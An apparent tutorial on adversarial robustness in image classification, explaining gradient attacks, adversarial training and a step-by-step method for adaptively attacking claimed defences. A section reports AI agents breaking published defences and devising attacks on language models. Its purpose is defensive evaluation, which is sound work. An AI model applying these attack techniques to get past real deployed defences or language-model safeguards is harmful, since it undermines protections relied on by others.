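# Adversarial robustness without adversarial training: self-supervised objectives and multi-head networks

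## Gradient attacks, adversarial training and the cheaper routes proposed

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classification. A neural network that labels photographs almost perfectly will usually mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute those changes quickly. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The most dependable defense so far is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the resulting images. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and the finished network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Researchers have therefore proposed two methods that need less computation.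 One trains the network partly on tasks made from the images themselves (self-supervised learning). The other gives the network several outputs, which an attacker might find hard to fool together.

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

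### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little until its author specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls these assumptions the threat model. Most work on CIFAR-10 assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its architecture, trained weights and defence, and who wants to cause any wrong label. The paper justifies the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a designer should never count on the method staying secret. A model that resists a white-box attacker also resists one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

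The attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the image $x$, and the norm of $\delta$ must not exceed a budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no entry of $\delta$ may exceed ε in absolute value. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual choice of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 steps in 8-bit colour. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall length of $\delta$, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

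Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers obey no such limits, but they defend the convention because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Even a perturbation limited to 8/255 can sometimes change an image so much that its label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 test images on which a strong attack fooled their best network. Based on answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable object of the labelled class. Perfect scores on this benchmark are therefore probably impossible, even for people.

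Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack under a given threat model. This figure is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst possible attack under that threat model, since a stronger attack may cause the model to misclassify more images.

### From one gradient step to many

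Training a network means computing how its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a measure of error on image $x$ with true label $y$, responds to the weights $\theta$, and moving the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can run the same machinery with the weights held fixed and ask how the loss responds to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

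$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the max norm limits the change to each input separately. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the inputs, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at input $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_i$. Pixels with a tiny gradient therefore change as much as pixels with a large one.

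A linear classifier shows why this does so much damage. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and the sign of the score decides the class. The attack makes every input push the same way, so the score moves by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now let each input move by the same 8/255, but toss a coin for its direction. Most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

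$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The attack changes the class of an image with a score of 0.5, while random noise would have to shift the score by nearly 29 standard deviations to do the same. The attack's shift is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times the standard deviation of the shift from noise, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs.

Adding random noise to the training images is a poor defence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained without a defence got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. Two networks trained on noisy digits got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

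But deep networks are not linear, so the linear account fits them only loosely. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The way many small changes add up still helps explain why networks with high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable. However, a gradient computed at the original image can become inaccurate well before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

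Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of size α, often 2/255. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image, and in practice also any that has left the valid colour range. Attackers repeat this for anything from 7 to 100 steps, and may start again from other random points and keep the best result. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.)

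Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This assumes that the gradients are useful to the attacker, but some defences make them less useful without making the network more robust, which is known as gradient masking. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network from 94.8% to 0.0%.

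### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, they run the attack against the current weights, then update the weights on the attacked images. They cannot prepare the adversarial examples in advance, because every update changes the network and makes the old examples less effective. With seven PGD steps per batch, Mądry and colleagues obtained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack.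 The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

Most of the added computation is in the inner loop. Bartoldson and colleagues count it in units of one forward pass through the network. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one to compute the output and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each PGD step takes about 2, since the attack requires the gradient only with respect to the image, so ten steps take 20. Their version adds one pass on the clean image and about 6 units for a weight update that uses both the clean and the attacked copy, for a total of 27, nine times the ordinary figure. Robust networks also need to be larger. The smallest ones that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. Robust networks also benefit from far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their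 best network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

Faster forms of adversarial training weaken the argument that it takes too much compute. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reused the gradients from each weight update to build the attack, and reported training 7 to 30 times faster than with other strong methods. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a single FGSM step, which earlier researchers had dismissed, but started it from a random point. Their network trained in about 12 minutes and kept 46% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training on the same accelerated schedule took 69 minutes and gave 51%. According to *SORA* (2026), one-step adversarial training needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, compared with one of each for ordinary training.

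The one-step method is sensitive to step size. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy fell to zero, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Still, a method meant to use fewer resources than adversarial training should be compared with those 12 minutes as well as with the 300 million images, and one that stops at 40% robust accuracy saves little.

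The loss of clean accuracy is harder to eliminate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. About half of the comparisons across the whole benchmark use a similar architecture rather than an exact match, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches alone give a similar gap of 7.92 points.

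Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error into two parts: natural error, where the model is wrong on the original input, and boundary error, where it is right but an adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how to trade one against the other. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, examine why accuracy and robustness conflict, using a toy problem in which the conflict is provable.

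In the toy problem the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to a small multiple of the label plus random noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, the multiple is 0.03 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training will use that average. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can then shift every weak feature towards the wrong label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03 times the label and makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of 0.06 barely changes the strong feature, which is ±1, so a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time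 with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this applies to every classifier on their data, however it is trained. When the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. If photographs resemble this toy problem, a method that trains without adversarial examples should also lose clean accuracy when it makes a model truly robust, and a report of a large robustness gain with no such loss deserves closer scrutiny. The resemblance is only partial, though. With few training images, the same researchers found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

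One of their side experiments matters more for methods that need less computation. On MNIST, they restricted a linear classifier to features that correlate fairly well with the label, and ordinary training, without adversarial examples, produced a robust classifier. So ordinary training might be enough if some other process could give a network the right features and keep out the fragile ones.

### Backbones, heads and puzzles without labels

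It helps to cut a network in two. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. A head reads the features and makes one kind of prediction, and it can be as small as a single linear layer. Several heads can share one backbone. (They have nothing to do with the attention heads inside transformer networks.)

A self-supervised objective is a training loss whose targets come from the input, so that no person has to label anything. The simplest to describe is rotation prediction, which Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, introduced. They turn each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train the network to tell which turn it is looking at:

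$$L_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p\left(r \mid \text{rot}_r(x)\right)$$

Here $r$ runs over the four angles and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct one.

Other objectives use two "views" of one image, such as two random crops with altered colours. Contrastive learning trains the backbone to give the two views similar features that differ from those of other images. Self-distillation trains one copy of the network, the student, to predict what a second copy, the teacher, computes from the other view, without comparing them to other images. The teacher's weights are typically a slow moving average of the student's. Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in.

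A developer can add such a loss to ordinary training, with one head for the labels and another for the puzzle. Alternatively, the developer can pretrain the network on the puzzle, then replace the puzzle head with a new one for classification. This second stage is called a linear probe if the backbone stays frozen and the new head is linear, and fine-tuning if training on the labels also updates the backbone. On CIFAR-10, Gidaris and colleagues reached 91.16% clean accuracy with a small convolutional head on frozen rotation features and 92.17% after fine-tuning, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture trained only on labels.

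Freezing the backbone does not protect it from attack, because a white-box attacker computes gradients through the head and backbone together, regardless of which was trained last. Fine-tuning is also risky, because ordinary training on labels encourages the network to use any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones that pretraining may have left out.

### Two proposals and a boundary

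The argument for self-supervision is that predicting an image's rotation requires a network to model shape. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a zebra, whose stripes may be enough to identify it but do not show whether it is upside down. Gidaris and colleagues observed that their rotation network attended to eyes, noses, tails and heads. If the fragile features lie in fine texture, a network trained to model shape might depend on them less. However, $L_{\text{rot}}$ has no inner maximum, so it does not penalise a network for recognising an upright image by a faint pattern that an attacker could erase. Experiments are needed to show whether the network learns to rely on shape instead.

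In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) try an ambitious version of the proposal. They pretrain an unusual backbone to predict one view of an image from another, then fine-tune it on labels in the ordinary way. A main reason they give is the amount of computation adversarial training requires.

The argument for using several heads is that an attacker who wants to fool all of them must find one small change that raises every loss at once. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out that the gradient of the average loss is the average of the heads' gradients, and that gradients pointing in unrelated directions partly cancel. For $M$ independent tasks, the combined gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The same kind of cancellation made random noise weak in the linear example. It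 helps less when the heads' gradients are similar, which is likely when they predict the same label from the same features. The argument also assumes that the attacker needs to fool every head. An attacker interested in a single output can ignore the rest, and Mao and colleagues treat this as a separate attack that is more effective against the chosen output.

A method that uses adversarial examples anywhere in training is not evidence for either proposal. This rules out some well-known results. In their main robustness experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues add a rotation-prediction head to a network under PGD adversarial training, which raises robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4%. The gain shows that rotation prediction can assist adversarial training, but not that it can replace it.

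A method that claims to avoid adversarial training must also avoid it in pretraining. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical analysis of simple transformers, finds that robustness from adversarial pretraining can carry over to new tasks on which the model sees only clean samples, while standard pretraining gives no such result even with unlimited data. A developer who fine-tunes an adversarially pretrained backbone on clean images is therefore still using adversarial training, even though someone else carried it out. So is a developer who trains a model to copy the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher.

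Methods without adversarial training can still use random noise, crops and rotations, because these are not computed to fool the model. The category also includes methods like the one in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), which puts a small classification head on the frozen features of an image generator trained without labels or attacks. The resulting classifier gains some robustness, but its clean and robust accuracy are both lower than those of the best adversarially trained networks.

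## How to attack a model when the attacker knows the defence

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound because, when an attack fails, we can't tell whether it missed an adversarial example or none exists within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

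An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers reported one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, reducing most to the accuracy of a baseline model. Almost all of the thirteen had already faced adaptive attacks. They were chosen for variety, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, but none were dropped after the results were known. The attacks needed no new techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

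The order of work matters, because a mistake in running the model or computing its gradient makes every later result meaningless.

### Why a gradient may mislead an attack

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of gradient masking:

- **Shattered gradients.** The network contains an operation with no useful derivative, or numerical errors corrupt the derivative. Rounding each pixel to one of a few levels is an example, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere.
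- **Stochastic gradients.** The model draws random numbers at test time, so each gradient belongs to a slightly different network from the one that will judge the image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Very long computations cause these, for instance when a model feeds its output back into itself many times. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about $10^{-15}$ of it is left.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

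Developers can mask gradients unintentionally. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues that found masking even in TRADES, under certain choices of batch size, learning rate and trade-off weight. Anyone who trains without adversarial examples should therefore check for masking, even if nothing in the design seems to obstruct gradients.

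### Step 1: reproduce the model's decisions

The evaluator first writes a function that takes pixel values and returns the scores the model uses to pick a label. This function should include everything the model does to an image in normal use. Its accuracy on clean test images should match the published figure, and a mismatch means something is wrong with the set-up.

Batch normalisation is a frequent cause of failed attacks. It rescales features by their mean and variance, which come from the current batch of images in training mode but are fixed in test mode. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found that the developers of one defence had attacked it with these layers in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. With the layers in test mode and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the defence's robust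 accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

When a model has several heads, the evaluator has to determine which of them affect the final answer. The attacker can ignore a rotation head that was used only during training. If the model averages the probabilities from five heads, the attack should target that average. If the model repairs each image before classifying it, the attack should include the repair step. Some models use a self-supervised score to reject suspicious inputs, so the attacker must change the label while keeping the score acceptable. Zimmermann and colleagues re-examined a defence of this general kind, with a separate detector, whose original evaluators had attacked only the classifier. Attacking both parts reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

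### Step 2: obtain a usable gradient

Some models contain a part that nobody can usefully differentiate. Athalye and colleagues keep that part when they compute the model's output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They named the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The simplest case is a filter $g$ that cleans an image before the classifier $f$ sees it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can treat the filter's derivative as 1:

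$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the real filter, takes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered image, as if the filter changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. It is a mistake to use the same approximation when computing the model's output, because the attacker is then attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so made the attack far weaker or useless.

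If a defence runs a long optimisation to move each image onto a set of "natural" images, gradients through that optimisation can vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid this by searching directly among images that the optimisation leaves unchanged, so the gradient does not have to pass through the long computation.

A single step of FGSM is a quick way to check that the gradient is useful, because it should fool the model much more often than random noise of the same size. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses this check after building the gradient and before running a full attack. In one defence from the paper, the code defined the gradient of a non-differentiable part as the sum of the input pixels. FGSM exposed the problem, which a test for zero gradients would have missed.

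### Step 3: choose a loss that tracks the decision

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many evaluators had used losses without this property, so their attacks could fail even with a perfect optimiser.

When a network has several heads, an attacker can easily maximise a loss that doesn't match the network's decision. Suppose that three heads vote on the label and the attacker maximises the sum of their losses. One perturbation raises the first head's loss to 12 and leaves the others at 0.1, for a total of 12.2, but the vote is still two to one for the right label. Another raises two heads' losses to 1.5, just enough for both to predict the same wrong label, and leaves the third at 0.1. This perturbation changes the outcome, but its total is only 3.1, so the attack will select the first one instead.

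A consistent alternative is to pick a wrong class and compute, for each of the three heads, that class's score minus the highest other score. The attacker then maximises the second-largest of the three differences. Once it is positive, at least two heads vote for the wrong class. If the model averages its heads' probabilities instead, the natural starting point is the cross-entropy of the average, since this treats the whole model as one classifier.

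Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack on the full defence and adding complications only when it fails. Their successful attacks were all simpler than the ones in the papers that proposed the defences. Complex defences often depended on one or two components, and attacks aimed at those components were easier to optimise.

They also used feature matching, in which the attacker alters an image, say a cat photograph, until some inner layer of the network computes similar features for it and for an image from another class, such as a truck. This suits a shared backbone with several heads because, if the features matched exactly, every head would give the same output for both images, and so would the whole model, however it combined the heads.

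The attack's loss must also use the true label. Zimmermann and colleagues traced one inflated result to an attack that moved images away from the model's predicted label, which sometimes corrected the prediction when the model was already wrong.

### Step 4: average over the model's randomness

For a randomised model, a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the draws that the model will make at test time. Expectation over transformation, or EoT, therefore looks for a perturbation that works on average. At each attack step, the attacker runs the model $n$ times on the same image with fresh random draws $r_i$ and averages the gradients:

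$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

The random error in this average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 20 draws it is about 4.5 times smaller than with one. If accuracy under attack keeps falling as $n$ rises from 20 to 40 to 80, 20 draws were too few.

When a model's outputs vary between runs, average accuracy over several fresh runs is a fairer measure. If the model still classifies an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs, an evaluator who tries the image 20 times and counts any error as a successful attack has about an 88% chance of recording it as broken. A single run can also mislead, in either direction. Buntender's *AutoAttackFix* modifies the code of the standard attack suite described in the next step. According to Buntender, the original code judges each example by one evaluation and so underperforms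 on models whose outputs vary.

### Step 5: run AutoAttack

Hand-tuned attacks are hard to compare because a defender who wants a good result has little reason to tune them well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings.

**APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore widely. After 22 of its 100 steps, and then at shortening intervals, it checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

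**Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy can fail numerically. A network computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities. If the right class leads every other by 110, the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the gradient disappears. Dividing all logits by 10 would restore it without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein avoid the problem with a ratio that does not depend on scale:

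$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $z_t$ is the logit of the wrong class the attack targets. In the denominator, $s_1$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10.

**FAB** searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves the input towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε.

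**Square** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the model's scores towards a wrong answer, for up to 5,000 tries.

Croce and Hein's results on three CIFAR-10 networks, with ε at or very near 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. The first is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The second has such large logits that its cross-entropy gradient is zero almost everywhere. The third keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs it keeps.

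| Accuracy (%) | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Very large logits | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| $k$ largest outputs only | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other, and Square was weaker, as expected of an attack that doesn't use gradients. On the second, an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported almost perfect robustness. On the third, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square did best, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

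Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

The full suite of four attacks is slow, and ordinary robust models don't need all of it. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested different combinations of the attacks. On three adversarially trained networks, the two APGD attacks found essentially all the adversarial examples that the full suite did. On one of these networks, the pair took 556 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 2,449 for the full suite. On a fourth network, which masks its gradients, adding Square raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. A developer can therefore use the APGD pair for daily checks, but a claim of robustness without adversarial training requires all four attacks,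 because gradient masking is a likely explanation for the result.

For randomised models, Croce and Hein changed APGD to average 20 gradients per step and use its untargeted losses. Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs, and stops after 1,000 tries. They dropped FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. The "rand" version in the released code runs only the two APGD attacks, so the evaluator has to add a gradient-free attack separately.

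Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, but it does not replace an attack designed for the model. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, meaning the lowest that anyone has demonstrated.

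### Step 6: try attacks that ought to be weaker

A black-box attack, which uses neither the model's weights nor its gradients, should never do better than a white-box one. If it does, the white-box attack is faulty. This makes weak attacks useful as tests, and Athalye and colleagues list several comparisons of this kind. Masking is likely in each of these cases:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
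- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

The two main kinds of gradient-free attack are those that use the model's scores, such as Square, and those that use only the predicted label, which still work when the scores are useless or hidden. It is also worth running a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on another network and applies them to the defended one. A good source network is the defended network without its unusual component, or the same backbone with a new linear head, because the features stay similar while the suspected cause of masking is gone. If these examples succeed more often than the direct attack, the evaluator should return to step 2.

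Tramèr and colleagues also use gradient-free methods as the main attack when a loss is sound but hard to differentiate.

### Step 7: raise the number of steps, then the budget

An attack has converged when adding steps or random starting points no longer lowers the model's accuracy. To check this, the evaluator doubles the number of steps until accuracy stops changing, then does the same with the number of starting points. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. The evaluator also has to vary the step size, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, often at a poor solution. Accuracy that stops falling at a single step size is therefore weak evidence that the attack has converged.

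Next the evaluator raises the attack budget ε. A larger budget should always make the attack more successful, and accuracy should eventually reach zero. With colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat chance on ten equally common classes. With ε = 1 the attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a truck. If a network still scores 30% at ε = 1, the attack is failing and its result at 8/255 can't be trusted.

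Passing all these checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs from Athalye and colleagues (three comparisons between attacks and two tests with larger budgets) as a sufficient test. Some masked models show none of these signs. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about their own checklist of evaluation flaws, whose items they call "neither necessary nor sufficient".

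### Step 8: plant an adversarial example and look for it

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test, comparable to a unit test in software. It keeps the backbone and replaces the head, once for each test image:

1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget around the image, and at least one point exactly at its limit.
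2. Compute the backbone's features for all of them.
3. Train a new linear head to separate the inner points from those at the limit. Scale its weights so that its logits have the same range as the original ones, and skip the image if the head cannot separate the points perfectly.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the clean image, with exactly the attack used in the original evaluation.

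The clean image is in one class and the points at the limit are in the other, so at least one adversarial example exists by construction. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries to the model. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and they count the attack as failed if no version allows that.

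They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Stronger attacks had already broken some of these defences and broke the rest in the same study. Eleven of the original evaluations failed the test. For the defence with the batch-normalisation fault, the original attack scored 4% and the corrected attack scored 100%.

The test works unchanged on a self-supervised backbone with a linear classifier. For a defence with several output modules, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an equal ensemble of two-class modules. The test cannot detect an attack that uses the predicted label in place of the true one, because the planted model always classifies the clean image correctly. In another case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and they could not make the test harder. A good score is therefore a minimum requirement for the attack and does not establish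 that the defence works.

### Step 9: score each image against every attack

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The lowest accuracy under any single attack overestimates robust accuracy, because different attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test set, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but robust accuracy is zero. In the table above, the third network's accuracy was 20.44% under Square alone and 18.50% under the four attacks together. For randomised models, Croce and Hein choose, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs.

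The evaluator should save the attacked images and score them with a script that shares no code with the attack. The script loads the original images, their true labels and a fresh copy of the model in test mode. It checks that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, that all values lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's answer is wrong. This catches attacks that accidentally exceed the budget and models that change during the attack. The evaluator should save the images at full numerical precision, since rounding to 8-bit colour can undo an adversarial example close to the decision boundary. Publishing the files also lets others confirm a break without rerunning the attack.

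### AI agents as evaluators

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack, though part of the work was already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break image defences far more effectively than a person could by hand, and that people wrote the code to run them. AI agents can now write some of that code.

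*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents break published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of image defences, most of them from messy research code, and added 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as course exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. The benchmark scores only those images, and counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%.

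In an earlier round, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. FGSM worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before any attack began, and many were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so a current one would probably do better. The remaining failures had more to do with the attack itself, since the agent never found a remedy when masked gradients made PGD fail.

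More recently, agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised new white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum standard for evaluating defences. For image classifiers, an agent is already a cheap addition to the nine steps, since an attempt in the 2025 tests cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. If the agent's saved images pass the separate script, the defence is broken. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust, particularly if the agent never got past the second step.

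## How to choose fair baselines

A sound attack measures how robust a model is. To credit that robustness to self-supervision or extra heads, a developer has to compare the model with otherwise identical models that lack them, because many ordinary training choices also change robust accuracy.

### What must be held equal

If a new loss is introduced with more data, a longer schedule or a larger network, a comparison with the baseline can't show which change produced the gain. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.85% with only real training images to 73.77% when synthetic images made up 90% of the training data. In separate tests with AutoAttack, extending training from 2,000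 to 6,000 epochs (passes through the training set) raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%, while a larger network reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs.

If a model trains for 400 epochs on a self-supervised task and then for 400 on labels, its control needs 800 epochs on labels and no self-supervised task. A second control trained on labels for 400 epochs is also useful, because longer training can make a model worse. If the pretraining used unlabelled images from elsewhere, the developer should also pretrain a version on the labelled training images alone.

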